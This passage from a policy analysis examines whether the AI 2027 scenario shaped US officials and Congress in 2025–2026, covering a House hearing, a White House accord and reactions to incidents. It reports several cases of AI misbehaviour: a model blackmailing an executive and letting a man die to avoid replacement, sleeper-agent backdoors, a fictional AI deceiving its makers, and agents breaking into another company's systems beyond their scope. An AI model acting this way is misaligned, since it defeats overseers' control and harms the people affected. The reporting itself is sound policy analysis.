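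The order at least shows that not everyone in the administration wanted to race without checks. But no official in Transformer's account connects it with AI 2027 or any other scenario, and its emphasis on cyber capabilities fits the alarm about Mythos much better.

The order would also have missed most of the danger in AI 2027, where Agent-4 is already dangerous while it does research inside OpenBrain. Testing a model before release can come too late if the model has already helped build its successor. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, thought the order's 30-day review period was a reasonable compromise, but pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew about it.

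### The White House Accord

The next step also relied on the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding".

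The accord became more specific on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories and they agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives. The signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
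| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will put internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are supposed to "monitor the alignment of models" in critical areas and keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that they must also cover cybersecurity and biology, and that the companies will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

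In 2025, the White House wanted to understand models so that soldiers could rely on them. By December 2026, it was asking companies to watch for models that go where they shouldn't, most likely because models had done this during the summer, in incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere. This request is closer to the loss-of-control warning than anything in the Action Plan. The White House statement, as CNA and Folha de Pernambuco report it, doesn't mention a scenario.

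OpenBrain would probably have met these deadlines. Its safety team monitors Agent-4 and finds the evidence that leads to the vote. But nobody has agreed in advance what finding would make the company stop, and the reported commitments don't specify one. A company could write a stopping rule into its own minimum standards by the end of January, but it would then have to keep a voluntary promise when it had the most to lose by doing so.

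### Trump's "Super Intelligence"

On the day he signed the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in official communications where the law allows. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that the order also calls for a proposed federal definition of the term.

The new name makes officials' remarks harder to interpret. When an American official says "superintelligence" now, he may mean a chatbot rather than an AI that outdoes every human expert. The word used to be a small clue that the speaker had come across forecasts like AI 2027, but it is now an even weaker one.

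Trump himself doesn't seem to expect AI to take over. In mid-September, after several heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace, he warned against slowing down and said "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen (Duster, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, 2026). He also said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). That month he phoned Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience over speakerphone that robots and AI wouldn't take over the world. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said. He added that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who didn't want it to happen, possibly including China.

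In November Trump sounded a little more open to rules. He told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails but wouldn't accept any that put America in "a deep second position" (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). The interviewer was Ross Douthat (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*), who had questioned Kokotajlo and Vance about AI in 2025.

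Douthat reminded Trump that some AI executives put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 percent. Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway, and that the risk wasn't as real as people said and could be managed. He thought the Justice Department could manage it, and said he had advised the head of one large AI company to get ready to go to prison. Both this approach and Vance's wish to hold companies accountable depend on prosecutors still being able to act after something has gone wrong.

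Trump's mention of China isn't strong evidence of what was on his mind, because the question may have already mentioned China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* describes Douthat as asking whether America should accept AI's risks in order to beat Beijing. But Trump had brought up China in the call with Huang without being asked such a question.

Trump doesn't fit either of the descriptions at the start of this section well. On 20 November he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," which a person who thinks AI is an ordinary technology wouldn't normally say. But he also called an AI takeover a hoax, which someone who had accepted AI 2027's account of a takeoff wouldn't do. He seems to accept that the stakes are enormous but reject the idea of losing control of AI, which leaves only the message about competition. He may not have a forecast in mind, though, since he could say the same of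 almost any contest he wanted to win. He doesn't mention AI 2027 in any account of these remarks.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave a more careful argument. In October Trump put him in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's work on AI. Sacks had left his post by then but still advised the President. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He said coming second would increase known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries, and being first would make those risks easier to deal with.

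Clayton's position resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a country should get ahead so that it has room to be careful. Clayton does allow for dangers that nobody has identified yet, but he didn't say when America would be far enough ahead to give up some of its lead for safety. A natural place to answer that would be his task force's report on AI's risks and opportunities, which is due within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027 if the 120 days began when Trump announced the task force.

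### Talks with China

Although its statements describe a race, the administration has also begun to talk to Beijing. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on the channel in late September 2026. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The day after the agreement, Trump said that the United States wouldn't be putting on the brakes.

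In a speech in November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and let each country warn the other quickly about serious incidents. The two sides would also compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he told his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences. He doesn't mention a scenario in either report.

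The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a back channel like this. A way to report incidents would help in that kind of crisis, when both governments already know something has escaped. It would do much less to stop a race, because neither country has agreed to slow down and comparing test methods doesn't let American inspectors see what a Chinese company is training. The deal in Plan A depends on such inspections.

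Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff quotes the wording that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xi went further, calling for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to a Chinese state news agency report carried by Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

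Meanwhile, the United States and China kept competing. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, a move China opposed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes chips and export controls as still among the biggest disputes between the two countries. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards and that his administration would keep its restrictions on advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, thought Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

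America can try to stay ahead of China and still want a telephone line for emergencies. The pledge about military decisions also addresses the real danger that a machine could start or escalate a war before anyone can stop it. But it wouldn't have prevented the disaster in AI 2027's race ending, where humans still take part in the decisions but rely on Agent-5's advice and approve what it proposes.

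## What did members of Congress take from them in 2025?

On 25 June 2025, about twelve weeks after AI 2027 came out, several members of a House committee brought up losing control of AI during a 100-minute hearing. The committee deals with competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party, and it had titled the hearing "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Everyone there would have talked about beating China whatever they had read, so members' unprompted remarks about control or automated AI research are better evidence of what they took from the scenarios.

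The U.S. House of Representatives' official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists sixteen members as present. Fourteen of them and three witnesses spoke, and nobody mentioned AI 2027, Kokotajlo or his co-authors.

### A date that proves little

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, is the only person in the transcript who mentions 2027. He mentions it four times, twice when discussing how much electricity AI companies would need and twice when saying that very powerful AI, a "country of geniuses in a data center", could arrive in late 2026 or early 2027.

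Clark had already given the same dates in March, before the similar scenario AI 2027 came out. In a newsletter interview, *5 questions for Jack Clark* (2025), he described systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners. His forecast was, if anything, bolder than AI 2027, in which OpenBrain's AI is still worse than the company's average scientist at choosing experiments in January 2027.

In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the committee that September, Clark (2025) also estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek was about six months behind the best American models. He based the figure on Anthropic's own tests of DeepSeek's models. In the scenario, DeepCent is equally far behind in mid-2026. A member who cited 2027 and a six-month lead could have got both from Clark rather than from the scenario.

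Some members already knew Clark's views well. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, recalled an earlier meeting at which Clark had described giving his diary to Anthropic's model, Claude. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, quoted from Clark's newsletter. Another witness told the committee about a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI may come sooner than anyone is prepared for. AI 2027 expresses that consensus, but members could learn of it in many other ways.

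### Beall's two races

That witness was Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He told the committee that America is in two races with China. One is a familiar contest for commercial, military and political advantage using AI. The other is the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of very advanced systems.

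In his written statement, Beall (2025) said the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and raised the possibility of a treaty. He left both out when he spoke, and suggested a "narrow dialogue" with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. But he mentioned losing control only in his spoken remarks, where he also asked Congress for a classified program to measure that risk.

Beall's distinction lets a politician who wants to beat China take the warning seriously without feeling disloyal. But both races use the same chips, companies and models. Beall wanted America to dominate the commercial race through "deregulation and acceleration", which would probably also bring superintelligence closer. In AI 2027, for example, the coding AIs that make OpenBrain the leading company also build Agent-4.

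Beall gave part of an answer when Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether differing state laws would slow America down. He said that what matters is America's speed relative to China's. If both start at the same speed, and America slows by a fifth to be careful while export controls slow China by a quarter, America moves at 80 percent of the original speed and China at 75 percent, so the American lead keeps growing. This works only if slowing by a fifth is enough to be careful, and nobody at the hearing knew how much careful work would slow America down.

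### Clark's "necessary but not sufficient"

Clark argued that America can win the race to build powerful AI, and that winning is necessary but not sufficient because "we have to get safety right". He had told Semafor, in *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), that America had "a whole pile of other work" to do.

Taken literally, this means that neither a careful country that comes second nor a careless winner will get a good outcome. It combines both messages but gives no guidance for when Congress has to choose between them, as the committee in AI 2027 has to. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, raised almost exactly that problem. He thought safety and speed were in conflict, and asked how much getting safety right might hurt America's chance of winning.

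Clark answered that he hadn't seen a trade-off so far. People buy cars with airbags and seat belts, and he expected safer AI to sell better too. This is reasonable for failures that customers can see, but an AI that has learned to look honest would sell as well as an honest one. Later in the hearing, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some risky uses of AI should need mandatory outside checks. Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of weighing safety against moving as fast as possible, which is hard to reconcile with what he had told Johnson.

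Clark also told Khanna that it was too early to decide whether voluntary testing was enough, because the tests had to come first. He wanted the tests ready within a year, which by his own forecast might leave about six months before powerful AI arrived. Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thought the right answer to Khanna was simply "yes", and complained that Clark kept pulling back from telling members how serious the situation was.

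The oddest step in Clark's case is a conclusion about China that he drew from an Anthropic experiment. Anthropic told its model Claude Opus 4, playing an assistant at a fictional company, that it would soon be replaced, and let it discover that the executive replacing it was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail him. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) stressed that the test was extreme and that models from every major AI company behave similarly. He concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

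The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. Clark used evidence about American AI, including his own company's, as a reason to worry about Chinese AI. American companies may well find and publish bad behavior more often than Chinese ones, and doing so is better than hiding it. But Anthropic hadn't shown that it could fix the problem it found.

Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark about possible conflicts of interest, mentioning Anthropic employees' past roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration. Clark answered that Anthropic's goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". Mowshowitz found this deeply disappointing, though he recognized that Clark was in a bind. Clark may have had little choice, since anyone who wanted this committee to listen to a warning about AI had good reason to promise victory first.

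The third witness, the defense strategist Thomas Mahnken, instead worried most that America would hamper itself by dwelling on everything that could go wrong. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk.

### How seven members put it

Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Mowshowitz thought it was a start, but most of the talk seemed to him to be rhetoric about democracy beating authoritarianism. Of the fourteen members who spoke, four raised the possibility of AI turning on people or escaping human control, and only one raised automated AI research.

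| Member | Losing control | China | Automated research | Joined control and China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (D) | Rogue machines; no release until AI is safe | Wants to dominate AGI | Nothing | Yes, one straight after the other |
| Moran (R) | AI may act in ways people can't control | America must win | AI will soon do its own | Yes, in one question |
| Dunn (R) | His computer might turn on him | Chinese AI might hide its real behavior | Nothing | Yes, moving from Claude to Chinese AI |
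| Tokuda (D) | Any country could lose control | China could too | Nothing | Yes, as a shared danger |
| Torres (D) | Nothing | The first to superintelligence will set the rules | Nothing | No |
| Moulton (D) | Limits on autonomous weapons | China is the concern | Nothing | Partly, through a treaty |
| Johnson (R) | Safety matters but may cost speed | America must win | Nothing | Yes, as a trade-off |

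### Krishnamoorthi's rogue machines

Krishnamoorthi's opening statement is the hardest to interpret. He played a film clip, which he said came from *The Matrix*, and told the committee it showed the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He described this army as a form of AGI, then immediately said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", which would try to surveil and suppress Americans at every turn, and added, "We cannot let this happen."

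Krishnamoorthi combined the fear of AI escaping human control with the fear of AI spying on Americans for Beijing. They differ because an AI that spies for Beijing is still under human control. By combining them, he made it sound as if the way to prevent a machine uprising was to keep AGI out of Chinese hands.

But a few sentences later he mentioned a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before the company released AGI, and argued that companies should build safer AI instead. He said nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, until we know it's safe. A politician who cared only about winning wouldn't say this, because a company that waits for proof of safety may lose its lead.

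He also asked about an American model at the end of his question time. Anthropic had run another experiment, in which an AI named Alex learned that a man named Kyle planned to replace it, and then had a chance to let him die. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark whether Alex had chosen to save itself. Clark talked about edge cases and published research, but Krishnamoorthi pressed him until he said "Correct."

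So he had taken in some form of the loss-of-control warning, but he may not have got it from AI 2027. He told the committee that his examples came from a film, a news report and Anthropic's research. He didn't explain why a company might be unable to tell that its AI was dangerous.

### The AGI Safety Act

That day, Krishnamoorthi and the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models. Krishnamoorthi also announced the AGI Safety Act, which he said he was still working on. It would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to follow the laws that apply to humans. A forum post called *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress* pointed out that he hadn't introduced it yet.

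Krishnamoorthi called the idea common sense. Mowshowitz agreed, but added that nobody knows how to make sure AGI meets either requirement. The law's effect would therefore depend on how strictly officials enforced it. If they demanded proof of alignment, no company could release AGI in the United States until researchers had solved the problem, which might take years. If they accepted a company's assurance, OpenBrain could probably have given one for Agent-4 before its safety team found evidence that it was misaligned.

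Krishnamoorthi also spoke of what companies *release*. Like Trump's 2026 order on testing, a rule about release would come too late for an AI like Agent-4 unless it also covered internal use. As for the requirement to obey human laws, most people obey the law partly to avoid prison or fines, and he didn't say what would deter an AI from breaking it.

The two bills are a useful check on his words. The bill he had ready dealt with foreign AI and data security, where he had a Republican partner, while the bill on losing control, which would have bound American companies, had only been announced. The first may have been ready sooner simply because a ban on government use of certain products is much easier to write.

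### Moran and automated research

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to the plot of AI 2027. He explained that programmers no longer write each rule that an AI follows, because the system in effect writes its own. He said he understood that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, "in ways sometimes that we can't control". He was the first person to mention automated AI research aloud, and the second-to-last member to speak.

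He asked how America could best harness automated research while keeping Chinese systems from gaining the same ability. Clark said that intelligence agencies should find out whether Chinese AI could automate research. He also returned to the blackmail experiment, saying that you wouldn't want an AI that occasionally tries to blackmail you "to design its own successor". That is nearly what Agent-4 does when it designs Agent-5. But he finished by presenting safety work as a way to win, saying that without it "you will lose the race".

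Moran had also asked what red line America couldn't allow China to cross. Beall said that AI systems are grown rather than built, and that nobody can take one apart to see how it works. He then drew the line at an AI that can build its own successors, because that is where "the danger starts". He meant any such system, wherever it was built. Moran said he absolutely agreed, compared the moment to the days when America established itself as a superpower, and concluded, "We have to win this race."

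Moran and Beall both saw automated AI research as the important threshold, but they wanted different policies. Beall wanted the government to start testing systems, including American ones, as they approached it. Moran wanted to help America reach it and keep China from doing so. He clearly understood that automated research matters and that people might not be able to control it, but he still treated it mainly as something for America to have first. He gave no source for what he knew, so the resemblance to AI 2027 may be a coincidence.

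The committee had some actual data on automated research. Clark's written statement includes a test in which AI models wrote code to speed up the training of another AI model:

| Who wrote the code | Median speedup |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1, original version | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek's R1, May 2025 version | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 (October 2024) | 26.25% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 200% |
| An experienced human engineer | 400% |

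The speedup is for one training task, so it differs from AI 2027's research speed multiplier. But the speedup from Anthropic's best model had risen from about 26 percent to 200 percent in roughly seven months, halfway to the human's result. Someone looking for early signs of a takeoff would have wanted to ask about that. Clark gave the numbers in a passage about how far behind DeepSeek was, and no member brought them up.

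### Whose AI might escape?

Dunn had read about the blackmail experiment in Clark's newsletter. He disliked the idea that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data, and asked whether he should worry. Clark said no, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it. Mowshowitz agreed that companies should publish, but noted that publishing the research doesn't explain why Dunn shouldn't worry.

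Dunn then asked whether an AI could behave normally for six months and then change, and added that he meant Chinese AI. Clark told him about Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular word or phrase triggers different behavior. Checking one model for this might take one of Anthropic's teams a month. Dunn said, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

Wildeford called that response perfect, and it suggests that Dunn was listening. But within two questions, Dunn's worry had moved from an American model to Chinese ones. In Anthropic's research, somebody deliberately trains the hidden trigger into the model. Avoiding Chinese models would protect Dunn from that kind of sabotage by China, but not from an AI like Agent-4, which deceives the American company that built it even though nobody sabotaged it.

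Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called the AI race "a race for control and governance". She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own advanced systems, with consequences for everyone, and whether any country, "including our own", could lose control and so create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with.

Tokuda's question links China to the problem of controlling AI without treating an American victory as the solution. If China's AI escapes, Americans are in danger however careful their own companies have been, so they have a reason to want Chinese developers to be careful too. AI 2027 also treats the danger as shared, but Tokuda could easily have got the idea from Beall's testimony, which she cited when she raised superintelligence.

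Tokuda had already asked about budget cuts and whether AI companies should pay for the power grid, and her time ran out, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing. Clark's written answers, submitted on 10 September, respond to Seth Moulton and Haley Stevens and mostly concern chips, DeepSeek and government testing. They don't address Tokuda's question.

### Reasons to win

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said America should pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, because the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. He then pointed out that in 2024 China had built more than 400 gigawatts of new power capacity, against just over 50 in the United States, and criticized a bill that would cut tax credits for clean energy. He did not mention that anyone might lose control of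 superintelligence.

Torres had accepted the stakes described in AI 2027 but not its warning about a winner that moves too hastily. He asked Clark whether the Manhattan Project was a false analogy, and Clark objected only that private companies, not the government, had started AI development. That answer gave Torres little reason to reconsider and strengthened his case for wanting power plants.

Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what countries do with AI "at the extremes". His main concern was autonomous weapons in the hands of adversaries who care less about civilian deaths, rather than the danger the scenarios warned about. He was much less worried about America, whose companies he said were following good norms on their own. He thought America had to win first, because it would be hard to "regulate from behind".

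Moulton had taken much the same position in a 2023 *Boston Globe* op-ed, which warned that if America fell short in the AI arms race, somebody else would set the moral guardrails. He can't have gotten that view from AI 2027, which came out later. When he asked how to begin on an agreement, his time expired just as Beall got to superintelligence in his answer.

Johnson's response best shows how the warning can change as it passes from one person to another. He said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. He then reminded Beall of Beall's own statement that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, and concluded, "We have got to win."

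Beall had actually said that the world could face a crisis if *any* nation developed superintelligence today, particularly a hostile one like China. In Johnson's version, the crisis comes only if America loses. Beall's mention of China made the mistake easy to make, and he didn't correct it when he replied. Johnson made it less than an hour and a half after hearing Beall testify in front of him, so an official who had read AI 2027 weeks before a meeting could surely make the same mistake.

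### The forum at the Capitol

Three months later, on 18 September 2025, about 80 people met in the Capitol to discuss AGI and global risk. The Federation of American Scientists organized the forum with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI and paid for the event. The federation's published account, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), names two members of Congress who attended, Democrats Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California.

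The discussion came closer to the concerns of AI 2027 than most of the June hearing did. One speaker defined AGI as a system that can "automate the process of automation" by greatly speeding up AI research. Speakers warned that systems built to achieve goals in competitive markets might deceive people or avoid being shut down if that helped them succeed. They also warned that such behavior could be hard to detect or stop.

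Panelists also questioned the idea of a race. They thought China was putting more effort into spreading AI through its existing industries than into reaching AGI, and that competition among companies was driving the pace more than competition between governments. They were skeptical of a Manhattan Project for AI, which Torres had invoked in June. They also saw signs that China's leaders were paying more attention to advanced AI and that elite policy circles were concerned, which is some evidence against Mahnken's suspicion that nobody in China was talking about the risks.

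Foster's and Lieu's reactions to all this aren't public. The forum followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Lieu joined Moran in sponsoring a "kill switch" bill in July 2026, according to *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office, but much else had happened by then.

AI 2027 doesn't appear in the account or in the background papers given to participants beforehand. Those papers cite *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's essay in favor of a U.S. lead in AI, as a proposal for a government-led project. They also report that the best AI then succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people over two hours, and that the length of tasks it could handle was doubling every seven months. If the trend held, AI might manage month-long software tasks by 2030. A legislator who relied on that estimate would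 have expected a much slower takeoff than a reader of AI 2027 would.

The organizers' policy options include better government testing, regular exercises on losing control of AI, a channel for companies to report incidents, and an office to coordinate the government's response. The organizers wanted measures that would be worth having however fast AI develops. That is sensible when people disagree about the future, but it also means a member could have supported the whole list out of worry about rogue AI, China, or both.

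### Did any legislator name the scenario?

It's hard to find a legislator in Congress or any other parliament who named AI 2027 on the record in 2025, though parliaments publish so much text that there may well be one. Members of Congress put other documents about advanced AI into the record that year, and these give a better idea of what had reached their offices.

At one House Oversight hearing, Representative Scott Perry submitted a report by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, on the ability of leading models to scheme against their users, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' list of hearing documents. At another, on 17 September, Representative Eric Burlison submitted an article about AlphaEvolve, an AI that designs algorithms (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The members may not have read what they submitted. The two documents cover deceptive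 AI and the automation of research, but neither is a scenario.

At the September hearing, Representative Nancy Mace, the chair, also asked the witness Samuel Hammond when a "singularity" might come and about the risks. According to a summary in the newsletter Nimitz Tech, he said that it could plausibly happen this decade and named losing control as one of the two greatest risks. So by then at least one Republican chair was willing to discuss a takeoff in public.

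A member of Britain's House of Lords did name the scenario, on 22 January 2026. The peer referred to the risks highlighted by "analyses such as AI 2027" and asked how the government was preparing the country and working with international partners, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The peer mentioned the scenario as a source of warnings and didn't bring up a race against China in that part of the question. Leaving out the race was probably easier for a British legislator, because Britain isn't one of the two countries racing in AI 2027.

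## Was it the scenarios or later events that moved lawmakers?

In the second week of September 2026, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action on AI (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). AI 2027 had been online for 17 months by then, so it probably didn't prompt that week's calls.

Several other events had happened. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted outside their permitted scope and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a slower pace, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Voters were also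 worried and would elect a new Congress in early November.

### What the dates rule out

Some lawmakers were frightened well before September. On 16 April, a House Oversight subcommittee held a quiet roundtable with AI executives and academics, according to a news account from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether America, in this AI race, "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, did not believe Congress would put guardrails in place and imagined a crisis in ten years' time. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, had almost the opposite fear, that an AI with its own moral views might stop American forces from using lethal force.

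Many members there were worried about Mythos, the Anthropic model that had also alarmed the White House that month. Crane didn't say what had caused his own fear.

Work on two of the year's main bills also began before some of the later events. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft law that included outside audits for catastrophic risk. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced plans for a ban on superintelligence. So the July incident can't explain the June draft, and Coxon's resignation can't explain the planned ban, which was announced five days earlier.

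AI 2027 came before all of these, so the timing doesn't rule it out as a cause. But it was just as available in May 2026 as in September, so it is a poor explanation for the sudden change.

### What members cited

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who heads the Commerce Committee, said on television the day after Coxon resigned that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". It reminded him of asking Elon Musk on his podcast a year earlier for the odds that AI destroys humanity, which Musk put at 10 to 20 percent. IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quotes Cruz and three other lawmakers. Representative Ted Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing his own bill, which suggests he already thought the case for it was strong. Trahan listed resigning researchers, models "breaking out of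 their labs" and companies that raced ahead anyway. Sanders cited a poll that he said showed Americans overwhelmingly wanted to ban superintelligence.

| Who | When in September | What they pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | 3rd | The Hugging Face incident |
| Cruz | 9th | Coxon's posts and Musk's odds |
| Lieu | 9th | Coxon's posts |
| Trahan | 9th | Resignations, escaping models, racing companies |
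| Sanders | 9th | A poll |
| Senator Josh Hawley | 9th | The Hugging Face incident and Anthropic researchers' odds of extinction |
| Representative Hakeem Jeffries | 13th | The chief executives' calls to slow down |
| Ten House members | 16th | "Recent incidents" |

Nobody in the table mentioned AI 2027 in their published remarks. Incidents and insiders clearly come up most often, but reporters and press offices chose these remarks, so the table isn't a survey of Congress.

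Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is the most useful case because he had spoken about the AI race in the spring. IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026) reports that at the April hearing he asked what good it would do to beat China if AI companies displaced millions of workers, took Americans' data and destroyed the intellectual property system. He already doubted the competition message, but his reasons were jobs, data and intellectual property. That month Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told him that as things stood, the winner of any race between America and China "is the AI", according to CSET.

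By September Hawley was using the language of rogue AI himself. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* describes his six-page letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which relies heavily on an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The letter also mentions three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*.

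Hawley had heard the loss-of-control warning in April, but he opened his investigation only after the incident. An incident would matter more to a senator because he can act on it. His subcommittee can demand documents from OpenAI about a break-in that happened and set a deadline, but it can't demand them from OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027.

The ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, made a similar case to their leaders. They called the incidents "warning shots" and asked for laws to protect infrastructure and the financial system "before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Sanders hosted his private briefing for senators the same day. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer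 of the field who now warns about it; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Nobody from the AI Futures Project was on the list. Sanders had announced the event as a discussion of the breach and of AI's dangers to humanity.

### Why some warnings worked better than others

Calls for restraint from the companies gave politicians some cover, because it is harder to accuse a lawmaker of crippling an industry when its own leaders have asked for restraint. Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted to slow development down "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*. But Anthropic had already called in June for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, as Transformer reported, and Congress didn't react in anything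 like the same way.

Others found the calls suspicious. President Trump asked when industry leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans who dismissed the warnings as a money grab. Even Cruz, who had called the thread concerning, shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that give to liberal causes, according to Hindustan Times. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

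Democrats had doubts as well. One senior committee member told Solender anonymously that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. A detailed story in which AI kills nearly everyone by 2030 would presumably have struck this lawmaker the same way. People don't have to trust a forecaster's judgment to accept that an incident happened, although they can still disagree about what it means.

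The influence of public opinion is harder to judge. After the November election, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cited an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two subjects, so it would count someone angry about an electricity bill the same as someone afraid of losing control of AI. Voters also passed dozens of local measures to restrict data centers, but Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes those mainly to utility costs, noise and strain on infrastructure. Voters' worries may explain why politicians wanted to address AI before an election, but not why so many talked about extinction.

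### Kokotajlo before the Senate

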